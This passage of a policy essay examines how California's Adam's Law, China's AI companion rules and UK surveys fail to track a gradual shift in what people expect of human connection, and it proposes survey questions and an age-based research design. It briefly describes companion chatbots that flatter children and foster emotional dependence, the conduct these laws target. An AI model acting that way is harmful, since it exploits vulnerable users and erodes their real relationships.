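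A second law, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide, goes much further for minors. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its requirements begin on July 1, 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the law defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, so it probably also covers some general assistants. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit minors must by default limit them to an hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

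These rules address several suspected causes of a baseline shift, but the monitoring they require is unlikely to detect the shift itself. Companies must assess the risk of specified harms, including "severe and reasonably foreseeable" psychological harm to a child. A gradual fall in what a whole cohort expects of friends would hardly qualify. Independent auditors will check whether companies follow the law, not how their users' lives change. The attorney general must also set up a complaint system by 2028, but people won't report a loss they haven't noticed.

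Outsiders will see little of what the auditors find. Earlier versions of the bill required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits (drafts collected by CalMatters, 2026). An analysis for the California Legislature describes a version that would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data. The final law contains neither provision. Companies need only post a high-level summary, and any full report the attorney general obtains is confidential.

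China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, come closer to addressing the problem. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not design services to replace real social interactions, and may not damage users' real relationships by inducing emotional dependence. Their safety assessments must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service. Companies must submit an assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

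Those figures would be useful to researchers elsewhere because they would show how quickly AI companions were spreading and among whom. They would not show what users would otherwise have done with the time they spent on them. The rules also exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, so they may miss much of the use of AI for companionship. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those users, 68% had turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5% to products designed for companionship.

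The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has published figures from the same survey. Another official survey, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found in 2025/2026 that 56% of adults had used AI that produces humanlike text or speech. Both results are useful for tracking adoption, but they don't measure how much human contact people have or how much they think is enough.

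Requiring companies to search their chat logs for signs of displacement would probably not fill the gap, because someone who has stopped ringing her brother has little reason to mention it to the chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined conversations with AI companions, apparently 72 judging by its percentages. Users said in only five of them that they had no need to talk to others.

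None of this monitoring would reveal a baseline shift, because none of it tracks both how connected people are and what they expect of connection over time. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that regulation should cover general-purpose AI and address cumulative changes in where people seek support. The cheapest way to begin would be to add a few questions to existing annual national surveys.

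Adam's Law could also help researchers measure the effects of AI companions. From July 2027, 17-year-olds in California will have limits that 18-year-olds don't. Researchers could compare how the gap between 16- and 17-year-olds and 18- and 19-year-olds changes after that date in California and in other states. Using these ages would help separate the law's effects from those of another new California law, which restricts addictive social media features for people under 16.

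The comparison would fail if companies applied the limits to all users or in every state, and it would be weaker if many parents relaxed the limits. It also needs a baseline, so researchers would have to question both age groups in the first half of 2027.
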